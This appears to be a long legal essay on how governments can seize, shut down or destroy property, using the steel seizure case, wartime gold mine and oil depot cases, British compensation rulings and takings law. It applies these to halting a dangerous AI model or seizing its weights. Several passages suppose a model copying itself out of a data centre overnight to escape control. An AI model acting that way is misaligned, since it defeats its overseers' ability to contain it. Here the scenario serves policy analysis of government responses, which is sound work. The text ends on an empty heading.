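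Justice Tom Clark thought the Selective Service Act would have worked. The government could have ordered steel for the makers of tanks and planes, and seized the mills once the strike stopped deliveries. The orders would not have had to cover a mill's whole output. The government could also have moved quickly. In September 1918 the War Department served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania metalware company and seized its plant the same day. Clark noted that the government never explained why it had not used the Act. Truman seems to have given up a sound legal basis without gaining much speed.

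### Black's rule and Jackson's categories

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Black (1952) wrote for the Supreme Court that a president's power to seize property must come from a statute or the Constitution. The government did not claim to be acting under a statute, so it relied on the president's roles as commander in chief and as the official who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Black held that a commander in chief cannot take private property at home to stop labour disputes from interrupting production. He also held that the duty to execute the laws did not justify Truman's order, because the order set its own policy rather than carrying out one made by Congress, and gave an official power to make rules under it, much as a statute would. Black thought it made no difference that earlier presidents had seized businesses without congressional authority.

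On this reasoning, the seriousness of the emergency is irrelevant. Four of the five justices who joined Black's opinion or its result were not willing to go that far and wrote at length about narrower grounds. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has become the one courts use most.

Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. He described three situations:

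- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president's power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act faces a heavy burden. Jackson's example was a 1936 case, *Curtiss-Wright*, in which the president had restricted arms sales abroad under a resolution of Congress.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory. Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, was an example. The Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion but does not say who may order it, and Congress approved Lincoln's action afterwards.
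- **The act conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Franklin Roosevelt lost such a case in 1935 after trying to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission against the policy Congress had set.

The steel seizure did not fall into the first group, because the government admitted that Congress had not authorised it. Jackson also ruled out the second, because Congress had already provided ways to deal with strikes and to take plants, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 the House had also rejected a general power to seize strike-bound plants, by more than three to one. That left the third group, in which Truman's claim was weakest.

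As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had himself defended Roosevelt's seizure of a California aircraft factory, which no statute clearly authorised. In the steel case, he said that seizure was different because the factory had defence contracts and government-owned machinery, and its owners had all but consented. He also said he would not let "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge.

### What the other justices left open

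Clark agreed with the result but not with Black's opinion. He believed that the Constitution gives a president extensive power in a grave emergency, but that the president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for that kind of crisis. If there is no such procedure, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. Clark voted against Truman because Congress had laid down procedures for this kind of crisis.

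Justice Felix Frankfurter found that Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits on their purpose, length or conditions. He took this as evidence that Congress wanted to control the power closely. But he expressly declined to decide whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period that ended automatically unless Congress approved. Justice Harold Burton also left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack.

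These reservations would matter in an AI emergency. Frankfurter thought industrial disputes gave Congress ample time to act, and the steel dispute had run for months. Congress would have far less time if a model began copying itself to outside machines overnight.

### The case for the president

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He began with the emergency, which the companies had not seriously disputed. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that 84 per cent of the output of certain alloy steels went into military goods, and that 35 per cent of another type of steel went into ammunition, most of it for Korea. The mills had no large stocks to draw on, and nobody could promise that a strike would be short.

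Vinson argued that Truman was carrying out laws Congress had already passed, not that a president may do whatever an emergency seems to require. Congress had voted enormous sums for weapons and had also told the president to control inflation. A strike would undermine the first programme, and ending the dispute with a large rise in steel prices would undermine the second. Truman seized the mills to preserve both programmes until Congress could decide what to do. Vinson compared this to a court order that keeps matters as they are while a case is pending.

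Much of the history also supported Vinson. Lincoln had seized railway and telegraph lines without a statute, and Congress had later confirmed the power. Taft had withdrawn public oil lands from sale in 1909 even though a law opened them to buyers, and the Supreme Court had upheld the withdrawal. Roosevelt had seized plants before the United States entered the Second World War. Given that record, Vinson thought the majority was reducing the president to a messenger who could only write to Congress while the disaster happened.

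Vinson did not see the Taft–Hartley Act as an obstacle to the seizure. The Act did not forbid seizure, its procedure was optional, and Congress had later allowed the Wage Stabilization Board to handle defence disputes as an alternative. The steel companies had not objected when Truman chose the board. Vinson also did not think the seizure was unfair to them, because the Fifth Amendment would guarantee compensation.

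Frankfurter's answer on the history is persuasive. Taft could point to 252 earlier withdrawals of public land over 80 years, and the government owned that land. Frankfurter found only three comparable seizures of private industry, all between June and December 1941. Vinson's point about time is harder to answer. Truman acted within hours and told Congress at once, and making a president wait for legislation could do great harm when the danger grows by the hour.

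### Whether an illegal seizure is paid for

Vinson said the owners would be paid on the condition that the taking was "not otherwise unlawful". Whether they would be paid for an unlawful seizure was one of the most practical questions in the case. The government wanted the courts to stay out of the dispute because the companies could sue for money later. The companies answered that they might have no right to compensation if the seizure was unauthorised.

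On 9 April, the government's lawyers conceded before Holtzoff that the companies could recover their losses either way. If the seizure was lawful, it was a taking, and the Court of Claims could award just compensation. If it was illegal, the companies could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some claims for wrongs committed by federal employees. Holtzoff accepted this, and it was one of his reasons for refusing to intervene.

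Pine disagreed. The Supreme Court had held in 1910 that an officer who takes property without authority from Congress is not acting for the government, so the government does not owe payment for a taking. An owner could not recover under the Tort Claims Act either, because it excludes claims against employees who are carrying out a regulation, even an invalid one. An owner might still sue the officer personally. In 1852 the Supreme Court had upheld a judgment against an Army officer who seized a wagon train during the Mexican War, and Congress had then paid the judgment. But no Secretary of Commerce could have paid for the steel industry's losses, and Congress might not have chosen to.

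In *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co.* (Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues, 1952), the appeals court sided with the government on this point. It relied on the government's concession and on the *Pewee Coal* decision, in which the company whose mine was seized had received compensation. Pine had already noted that *Pewee Coal* was a weak precedent because nobody in that case had asked the court to decide whether the seizure was legal.

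Black left open whether the companies could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure. He wrote that earlier cases had "cast doubt" on their right to do so, and that the harm to working businesses would be difficult to measure anyway. He gave both as reasons to decide at once whether Truman had the power to seize the mills. Justice William Douglas considered the seizure a taking that required payment. Since only Congress can raise the money, he concluded that only Congress can authorise a seizure or make one lawful afterwards.

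An owner who claims compensation for a seized plant may have to accept that the government had the authority to take it, which the owner must deny to get the plant back. Handing over a plant without protest and waiting for compensation is therefore risky, particularly if the legal basis for the seizure looks weak. The steel companies avoided this problem by obeying under protest and immediately suing for an injunction. An AI developer would have even more reason to do the same, because the harm from losing customers or having officials copy its model would be hard to value.

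The risk is probably smaller now than it was in 1952. In 1998 the federal appeals court that reviews takings claims distinguished between an official who has no authority and one who acts within the general scope of the job but gets the law wrong. The second official's act can still be a taking. That would help an owner if officials misread a seizure statute, but it might not help much if a president ordered the seizure without a statute.

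### The British answer

A British court had already considered a similar seizure. In May 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house administrative staff. The receiver managing the hotel for its creditors did not resist, but protested that the seizure was unlawful. The owners later claimed about £13,520 for the first nine months. The government said it had no legal duty to pay them, and offered only what a special commission thought reasonable for their direct losses.

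In court the government argued that the royal prerogative, the powers that remain with the Crown without an Act of Parliament, allowed it to take land in wartime without paying. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the argument on 10 May 1920. Dunedin (1920), in *The Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited*, reviewed more than two centuries of practice and found no example of the Crown claiming to take land under the prerogative without payment. More importantly, the Defence Act of 1842 already allowed the Crown to take land temporarily, on condition that it paid. Dunedin held that once a statute covers the whole of a subject, the Crown must act under the statute and cannot use the prerogative to avoid its conditions.

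The government also pointed to wartime legislation that let it suspend "restrictions" on acquiring land. Dunedin replied that a duty to pay the owner is not such a restriction. The Spectator (1920) welcomed the ruling, observing that under the government's theory nobody's house would have been safe from a Whitehall clerk who thought it necessary for defence.

The reasoning is close to Jackson's, but the remedy was different. The steel companies recovered their mills because the seizure was illegal, whereas the hotel's owners got rent because the War Office had statutory power to take the building. Dunedin noted that if the taking had been illegal, the owners could not have used their chosen procedure for suing the Crown, because the law treated such wrongs as the officers' own. They could therefore be paid only if they accepted that the War Office had acted lawfully. Parliament removed much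 of this difficulty in 1947 by making the Crown liable for its servants' wrongs.

### Jackson's categories since 1952

The Supreme Court adopted Jackson's approach in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), though it warned that real cases fall along a spectrum. To free American hostages in Iran, President Carter had agreed to release frozen Iranian assets and end lawsuits against Iran in American courts. The Court upheld the orders that carried out the deal, partly because a statute authorised them and partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. It also said companies with suspended claims could ask the Court of Claims whether the suspension was a taking.

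Presidents have usually lost in court when they acted against Congress's wishes. In 2008 the Supreme Court used Justice Jackson's categories to reject President George W. Bush's attempt to make state courts obey an international ruling on death-row prisoners. The main exception came in 2015, when the Court let the president disregard a law on how passports describe people born in Jerusalem, because the president alone has the power to recognise foreign governments. The president seems to have no similar exclusive power over factories or data centres inside the United States.

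The most recent major test concerned tariffs. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). This law gives a president economic powers against serious threats that come mostly from abroad. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law does not authorise tariffs. The government had conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose them in peacetime, so its case depended on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". The majority held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

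The decision therefore concerned Jackson's first category, and in particular how clearly Congress must authorise an action before a president can claim to be in it. Chief Justice John Roberts wanted explicit authorisation for such an extraordinary power, even in an emergency statute. He quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that Congress can end a declared emergency only by passing a law, which usually means overriding a veto. The same difficulty weakens Vinson's argument from 1952, since a president less accommodating than Truman could keep a seized plant until two-thirds of each house voted to override him. But only two other justices joined this part of Roberts's opinion. The other three in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

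The dissenters also found support in Jackson's opinion. As Lawfare explains, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that Congress often gives presidents broad discretion in foreign affairs, and Jackson had acknowledged that courts allow this. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* ranks the ruling beside the steel case as a rejection of executive power. That seems fair as to the result, although Congress could still give a president the tariff power by passing a new statute. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the tariffs stayed in force while the case was pending because the lower courts had suspended their own rulings, so a government can keep a contested policy in place for months even if it eventually loses.

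### A data centre in each category

If Congress passed a law letting the president seize any data centre running an AI model that officials had found to be out of control, a seizure under that law would have Congress's full support. The company would have little chance of getting its machines back while the finding stood. It could still seek compensation, and the government could not oppose that claim by arguing that the officials had acted without authority.

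Existing laws give only partial support of this kind. The Title 50 power applies when a company fails to deliver goods, and is meant to restart production. IEEPA may be more useful if a foreign company owns the data centre or has an interest in the model. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block dealings in such property or prohibit its use. IEEPA's text includes those powers but not tariffs, so *Learning Resources* should not be an obstacle. But IEEPA probably would not cover a purely American company serving American customers.

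Suppose Congress has passed no law on halting AI systems, and a model begins copying itself out of an American data centre at night. The president sends marshals to cut the power, informs Congress in the morning, and promises to return the site after ten days unless Congress approves a longer seizure. This is about the strongest possible case for the president acting alone. It fits Clark's test of gravity and closely resembles the short seizure on which Frankfurter reserved judgment.

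The company would reply that Congress has already addressed the issue by passing many laws on when the government may seize a plant. The government could answer that those laws are about getting goods produced, and that Congress has never considered seizing a plant to shut it down. The distinction is reasonable, but a judge who followed Justice Black would still require a statute authorizing the seizure. If the court ruled against the president after a few weeks, the model might already be contained, and the company might have to rely on Congress to pay for the lost time.

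The president's position would be much worse if Congress had debated a power to seize data centres and voted it down, or had required officials to get a court order first. Sending in marshals anyway would repeat Truman's mistake. A court would probably order the government out, perhaps within days, and the company could switch the model back on unless some other law forbade it. The company's claim for compensation would also be weakest in this case, because a clear refusal by Congress makes it harder to argue that the marshals were acting for the government.

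## Closed or destroyed but not taken over: gold mines, oil depots and the right to payment

A government can halt a business without running it, either by ordering the owner to stop or by destroying the property. Both resemble halting an AI system more than a wartime takeover or the steel seizure does. They have also usually cost the American government much less, because courts often decide that a closed or destroyed business has not been "taken".

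### The gold mines, 1942–1945

In 1941 the United States was running short of copper and other non-ferrous metals, and of the machinery to mine them. Officials gave gold mines the lowest priority for new equipment, and by March 1942 the mines had only the supplies they already held. Copper mines then began to lose skilled workers to the draft and to better-paid industries, and the only reserve of such workers was in the gold mines. The government had no legal power to move civilians between jobs, but it could close the gold mines.

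On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, issued Limitation Order L-208, which required operators of "nonessential" gold mines to start closing them immediately. Operators could break no new ore after seven days, and after sixty they could only maintain the buildings and machinery and keep the workings safe. Very small mines were exempt, owners could appeal on grounds of hardship, and wilful disobedience was a crime. The board never took possession of a mine. It revoked the order on 30 June 1945, after almost 33 months. The U.S. Supreme Court later reprinted the order in full.

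The first owner to sue lost. In 1952 Congress waived the time limit for other claims, and the Court of Claims later held that six companies should receive compensation. It rejected three other companies' claims because they had not shown that they could have kept mining without the order. The government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million if it lost.

In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, mainly because the government had not occupied or used the mines. Officials wanted the mines to stop using up equipment and labour; they did not need the gold. The owners had lost the most profitable use of their property, but under *Mugler*, the Kansas brewery case, such a loss does not always require payment. The Court also compared the owners' losses with other losses caused by the war, and called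 temporary economic restrictions insignificant beside "the widespread uncompensated loss of life".

The owners had also argued that the order was arbitrary. The Court admitted that a "disappointingly small" number of gold miners had moved to the copper mines, but it found that officials had considered the matter carefully. In a footnote citing the steel case, it added that the ordinary remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction. A company that thinks a shutdown order is baseless should challenge it while it is in force, since a later claim for money may fail even if the order achieved very little.

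Justice John Harlan, dissenting in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.*, thought the majority had decided the case on a formality. He wrote that no other order of the Second World War made a lawful, productive industry shut down at severe cost. The owners had no other use for a gold mine, and the government got everything it wanted, which was an idle mine and unemployed miners. If soldiers had taken the mines and left them idle until 1945, the government would plainly have owed compensation, as it did to the Pewee Coal Company. Harlan did not see why the result should depend on whether someone had planted an American flag at the entrance. He also distinguished L-208, which singled out a small group, from wartime price and rent controls, which affected nearly everyone.

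Harlan's argument is strong as economics, but the majority's view is the law, and the order is the closest American precedent for a stop order on an AI model. The match is imperfect because the Court relied heavily on the country being in a total war, and an AI emergency might come in peacetime. But nobody claimed that gold mining was dangerous, so a government stopping a harmful model would have an argument that the War Production Board lacked. The mine owners also still had their gold in the ground when the order ended in 1945, although a Senate committee thought some mines had suffered irreparable damage. An AI model switched off for the same 33 months would probably have lost most of its customers to newer ones.

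### The Manila oil depots, 1941

In December 1941 Caltex, Shell and other oil companies owned storage tanks, pumps and wharves in the Pandacan district of Manila. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc. et al* (1952) reports that on 12 December, as Japanese forces advanced, the Army stationed a control officer at the terminals and began taking much of the fuel. On Christmas Day the Army's chief engineer wrote to the companies that their depots "are requisitioned by the U. S. Army". Soldiers finished demolishing the depots at 5:40 p.m. on 31 December, while Japanese troops were entering the city.

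After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The companies accepted that the Army had been entitled to destroy the terminals and asked only for payment, but they lost by seven votes to two.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had dissented in the steel case six months earlier, wrote the opinion. He relied on an old common-law rule that, when a fire threatens a whole town, the authorities may pull down a few houses to save the rest without paying the owners. Earlier cases had required the government to pay for wagons and steamboats that the Army wanted to use, but the Army destroyed the Manila terminals only to keep the invader from using them. Vinson gave no weight to the word "requisitioned" in the Army's letter, which was in practice an order to leave the premises before the explosion.

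In a footnote, Vinson repeated an old story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor would not order the demolition of forty wooden houses for fear of being sued for trespass, and half the city burned. The story is a good argument for protecting officials from personal liability in an emergency, but a weaker one for leaving the owners to bear the loss, because a promise that the city would pay them might have reassured the Lord Mayor just as well.

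Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, made a similar point in dissent. The terminals were not a nuisance. The Army had destroyed them to help win the war, just as it requisitioned food and animals for the same purpose, and Douglas thought the public should pay in both cases.

*Caltex* is most relevant to a model that is dangerous because of who is about to obtain it. Suppose that hackers working for a hostile state have broken into a developer's network and are about to copy its model weights, and American officials wipe the servers first. The developer has done nothing wrong, and the model was safe in its hands. Under *Caltex*, the developer could still receive no compensation, at least if a court treated the theft like an enemy advance.

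### The Burmah Oil case and the War Damage Act

British forces did much the same in Burma a few months later, destroying the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon the day before the Japanese occupied the city. The company failed in the Burmese courts and then sued in Scotland in 1961.

In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords ruled for the company by three to two, with Lords Reid, Pearce and Upjohn in the majority. They accepted that the Crown could lawfully destroy the installations under the royal prerogative, without an Act of Parliament, but held that it had to pay unless the loss was "battle damage". That exception covered accidental and deliberate damage during fighting, and even a bridge blown up before the enemy reached it. Lord Reid distinguished losses that the position of the armies makes inevitable from those that a government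 chooses to cause as a precaution. Destroying oil installations so that the enemy could not use them later in the war fell into the second group.

British and American judges reached opposite results on very similar facts. Vinson asked whether the property would help the enemy, while the Law Lords asked whether the government had made a deliberate choice. Most decisions to destroy an AI model would probably be deliberate precautions in Lord Reid's sense, since officials would be acting on what the model might do.

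Burmah Oil never collected on the ruling. The previous government had warned it in writing that ministers would change the law if it won, and the new government introduced a bill to do so in 1965. Hansard's *War Damage Bill* records that Burmah Oil's group was claiming more than £31 million, and that with interest and eight other claimants the total came to between £84 million and nearly £160 million. Niall MacDermot, the Treasury minister arguing for the bill, said the Lords' distinction made no sense. A factory's owner would get nothing if a commander blew it up to block tanks, but full compensation if the commander blew it up to stop the enemy from using it. MacDermot also asked how Parliament could justify paying shareholders in full when war widows lived on modest pensions. Burmah Oil had already received about £4.75 million from a fund for rebuilding businesses in Burma.

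Many members of both Houses accepted the rule for the future but objected to applying it to past events. The House of Lords, sitting as a legislature, removed the retrospective part, and the Commons put it back. According to Hansard (1965), Burmah Oil then cut its claim to about £12.7 million, or just under £8 million after subtracting what it had already received. UK Parliament's *War Damage Act 1965* (1965) nevertheless abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. It also required the courts to dismiss the pending cases. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1995, when it no longer had any use, but the main rule remains.

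The Act applies only to wars in which the Sovereign is engaged, so it would not help a British government that destroyed a dangerous model in peacetime. Ministers would more likely use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations for the requisition or destruction of property "with or without compensation". Whoever writes the regulations decides whether owners are compensated.

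### How an American court would decide today

Since 1922, a regulation alone has been able to count as a taking, but until 1978 the Supreme Court offered few criteria for deciding when one does (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

Owners can most easily win a claim for payment when the government physically takes over their property. The government normally has to pay if it occupies property or carries it away, however good its reasons. In 2015 the Court applied this rule to movable goods, in a case about raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop under a price-support scheme.

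A written order can also be a physical taking if it forces an owner to let other people stay on the property. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent during the pandemic. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021 because the CDC had exceeded its powers. Landlords sued for compensation in *Darby Development Co. v. United States*, but the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case, reasoning that an unauthorised order could not be a taking. In August 2024 a federal appeals court revived the suit by two votes to one, without awarding any money. It held that the landlords had described a physical taking, and that the government could owe them compensation because the CDC had issued the order as part of its normal duties.

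*Darby* follows the 1998 ruling that officials who misread a statute can still commit a taking, which would help an AI company. Its physical-taking ruling is less useful to a developer, because a stop order keeps customers out rather than forcing the company to let anyone in. That part might help if the government instead made a company keep a model running for hospitals or the army.

If the government has not physically taken over a property, the owner can try to show a total loss of value. The main case is *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the law of property and nuisance already prohibited that use. But it said that owners of movable property should expect that a new regulation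 might make their property worthless. Ten years later, the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended.

Most other cases fall under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Court weighed the owner's loss and expectations and the character of the government's action, and found no taking, partly because the owner could still run the station at a profit. The test gives no weights to these factors, so the result of a new kind of case is hard to predict.

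Even a severe loss may go unpaid if the government was preventing a nuisance or acting out of necessity. The nuisance cases include *Mugler* and earlier decisions. The necessity cases include the Manila depots and a factory in Cuba that American soldiers burned in 1898 because they believed it harboured yellow fever. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia destroy healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards. The state had to choose which owners would suffer, and the Court allowed it to favour the apple growers.

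However, the necessity defense requires an imminent danger. The Forest Service deliberately burned timber on private land in California to stop wildfires from spreading, and the owner sued. The government argued that fighting a fire was always a necessity. In 2013 the appeals court for takings claims disagreed and let the suit proceed, because the government had to prove an actual emergency and an imminent danger. A model that might become dangerous in a year would probably not meet that standard.

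Kevin Marien, in *TakeTok*, applies these rules to a software ban. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to the American market. Marien argues that courts should consider the old exceptions for contraband and national security as part of deciding what an owner could reasonably expect. On this view, a company in a field that governments have long restricted for security reasons should expect more restrictions, even a complete ban, so the government owed ByteDance nothing. A federal appeals court also rejected ByteDance's takings claim in December 2024, but on the narrower ground that the company could still sell the app and so had not lost all of its value. A developer with a banned AI model might not have that option, because the government would probably not want the model sold to someone else.

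### Whether model weights are property

None of these rules would help a developer whose model weights were not property under the Fifth Amendment. A data centre is clearly property, but weights are harder to classify. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright probably does not cover them, because it requires a human author, and that patents suit definable inventions better than the mixture of data, computing power and know-how behind a model. It is also unclear whether the Takings Clause protects patents, so the developer's remaining option is to argue that the weights are trade secrets.

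A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company has kept it secret. Closely guarded model weights fit this definition well. The maker of an open model would have a much weaker claim, because weights published for anyone to download are not secret.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Pesticide companies had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register their products, and for some years the law promised to keep that data confidential. The Court held that the agency could not use data from those years to approve competitors' products without compensating the company that had supplied it. Companies that submitted data without such a promise had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and no claim to compensation.

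According to Musser, a court has only once struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court considered a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Two of the three judges found a taking but disagreed about why. One thought the total-loss rule applied because publishing a secret destroys it completely. The other thought that rule applied only to land and found a taking under the *Penn Central* test instead.

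The first AI company to rely on these cases was Elon Musk's xAI. In December 2025 it challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general information would reveal any trade secret. xAI had appealed by the time Musser wrote in June. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) had predicted that xAI would struggle. Hattingh also found the claim awkward because the government gets the property in an ordinary taking, whereas publication ends the secret without transferring it to anyone.

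All these disputes were about disclosure, whereas a government trying to halt a dangerous model would want fewer people to have the weights. A court would probably accept that secret weights are property, but the trade-secret cases give little guidance on what happens when the government leaves a secret intact and forbids the owner to use it.

### A stop order, a seizure and a deletion

Suppose an American company spent $2 billion training a model, keeps the weights secret and sells access to the model. Officials then find that the model can break into power stations' control systems and that the company's safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The officials could take the weights, delete them, or order the company to stop running the model.

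The company would probably receive nothing for a stop order. Because officials would not have occupied or removed anything, the gold mine case favours the government. To show a total loss, the company would have to explain why it could not repair the model and sell it again later, and why a rule about land should protect computer files. Under *Penn Central*, the size of the loss would help the company, especially if it had no other product, but its expectations would help less. Hattingh argues that xAI could not reasonably have expected to remain unregulated in such a new industry, and the same applies to the developer of a model with dangerous abilities. If the government could also prove the danger, it could rely on *Mugler* and might not need the other arguments.

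The company would have its best chance of payment if the order lasted too long. The Lake Tahoe ruling rested on the assumption that property recovers its value when a ban ends, as land usually does. A model may be obsolete within a year or two, so a "temporary" order could destroy nearly all its value. A court might then compare the length of the order with the model's useful life and find a total loss. The company would also have a stronger case if officials had stopped its model but left its rivals' equally dangerous models alone, because Harlan's complaint about singling out a few owners would then fully apply. The problem of stop orders arose in practice in June 2026, when an order took two Claude models offline.

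A seizure of the weights looks more like the raisin case. Officials would carry off the storage devices, or copy the files and wipe the originals, leaving the company without its model. The government would owe compensation by default, but it could avoid paying if it had seized the weights purely to prevent harm. In 2008 the appeals court for takings claims heard a claim from a drug wholesaler whose goods the government had seized as evidence against someone else. The drugs expired in government storage and became worthless. The wholesaler was innocent but received nothing, because the government had been enforcing criminal law and had not taken the drugs for public use.

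If officials locked the weights away, they could defend not paying by comparing the weights to the expired drugs. Using the model would undermine that defence, because the company could then point to the wagons and steamboats that the Army had to pay for. Sharing the weights with a competitor for safety research would be even riskier, since the pesticide case involved much the same kind of sharing.

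Deletion harms the company most, because the company can never use the model again, but deletion may be easier to defend. The government gains nothing it can use, and that point was decisive in *Caltex*. Officials would still have to show that the danger was imminent and that destroying the weights was necessary to avert it. Their case would be strong if the model were actively copying itself to other machines, but much weaker if the only copy were already on a disconnected drive in a government vault, where it could not attack anything.

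The government may therefore have to pay if officials take custody of the weights and spend a month deciding whether to destroy them, and may owe nothing if they delete everything on the first night. Yet the month of deliberation is often better for safety. Researchers could study the model, and the government could return it if the finding turned out to be wrong. A legislature could fix this problem by providing in advance that secure custody for a fixed period does not increase what the government owes.

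### The incentive to ban, and the case for paying

In the invented example of a 30-day seizure, the state would owe about $55 million under the laundry ruling. A 30-day stop order on the same model would probably cost the state nothing, although the company's losses would be similar. Officials with a limited budget would prefer the stop order.

That preference is harmless when a stop order would work. But a stop order leaves the weights with the company, which may have poor security or may not obey. A government that avoided taking custody to save money would be accepting a greater risk. Officials may also be less careful about imposing bans that require no compensation, since they do not have to weigh the danger against the expense. The gold mine order cost the Treasury nothing in compensation and moved few miners to copper, yet it stayed in force for almost three years. Officials might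 have lifted it sooner if they had been paying rent for the mines.

Paying for everything, though, would give developers less reason to avoid building dangerous models, since they would expect full compensation for any that were banned. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed more generally in 1984 that full compensation can lead owners to invest too much in property that the state may later need. The argument seems especially strong for AI, because the developer chooses what to train and usually knows most about the risks.

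Fairness also depends on where the danger came from. If a company released a model after ignoring its own failed safety tests, taxpayers have little reason to cover its losses. Douglas's argument in *Caltex* is much more persuasive for a developer whose weights officials destroy because foreign hackers are about to steal them, or for a data centre landlord who did not know what a tenant was running. MacDermot's answer, that everyone suffers in a war, does not carry over easily to an AI emergency, because one company might lose everything while the rest of the country lost nothing.

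Lord Shepherd, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said that under the *Burmah Oil* ruling an owner who destroyed an installation voluntarily would get nothing, while one who waited for the order would be paid in full. He used this as an argument against paying anyone. The same difference could equally support paying both owners, because a government facing a dangerous AI model wants the developer to switch it off without waiting for an order.

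Legislatures can pay for losses even when the Constitution does not require it. Musser recommends that AI laws include a procedure for compensation claims, partly because courts would then be less likely to strike down the whole law. He points to the arbitration system in the pesticide case. Farming offers a model for deciding whom to pay. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it destroys to control avian flu, but not for birds that have died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. Since December 2024, farms that have had an outbreak must generally pass a biosecurity audit before they can claim for another. An AI law could similarly pay developers that promptly report a dangerous model and refuse claims from those that hid the problem or neglected security.

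## Emergency buyouts under pressure: AIG in 2008 and Germany's gas companies in 2022

A negotiated buyout avoids most of the disputes that follow a seizure. The sale of a large company usually takes months, but in 2008 the US government gained control of American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, in a single evening. In 2022, Germany took control of three energy companies, two by order within days and the third through a negotiated purchase that took more than five months.

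### One evening in September 2008

AIG's insurance businesses were profitable, but its Financial Products division had sold contracts that insured investors against losses on debt, much of it tied to American mortgages. As those mortgages lost value, the investors demanded cash from AIG as security. On Friday 12 September, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. The estimate rose to $45 billion by Sunday and at least $75 billion by Monday, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Wheeler (2015) reconstructed what happened next almost by the minute in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*.

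The New York Fed first looked for private lenders. Bankers from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs worked through Monday night on a rescue loan, but they could not arrange one because AIG seemed to need tens of billions more than it was worth. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve's governors approved a public loan of up to $85 billion. AIG would pay about 12 per cent interest and give up 79.9 per cent of its equity. Officials kept the stake below 80 per cent because a larger one might have forced the New York Fed to put AIG's debts on its own books.

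That afternoon Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, called AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad. Geithner gave him two hours to get the board's approval and told him he would lose his job. The board met at about 5 p.m., and three law firms advised it. The only alternative was bankruptcy, and 11 of the 12 directors voted for the loan. Willumstad signed a signature page with nothing attached. AIG faxed the page to the New York Fed at 8:44 p.m., and the final summary of terms arrived seven minutes later.

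The two sides could move this fast partly because they left much unsettled. The summary was not legally binding, and it described the form of the equity as "to be determined". The New York Fed lent money immediately against separate short-term notes. Its staff were in AIG's offices the next morning with a new chief executive, whom the Treasury had found in three hours. The binding agreement followed on 22 September, and a trust acting for the Treasury did not receive the shares until March 2009.

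The government used the gap to improve its terms. AIG's directors had expected to issue warrants. These are options to buy shares at a fixed price, and they carry no votes until the holder uses them. The September agreement instead gave the government voting shares in return for $500,000 and the promise of the loan. This saved the government the roughly $30 billion it would have paid to use the warrants, and it kept AIG's ordinary shareholders from voting on the takeover.

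### Unlawful, but nothing to pay

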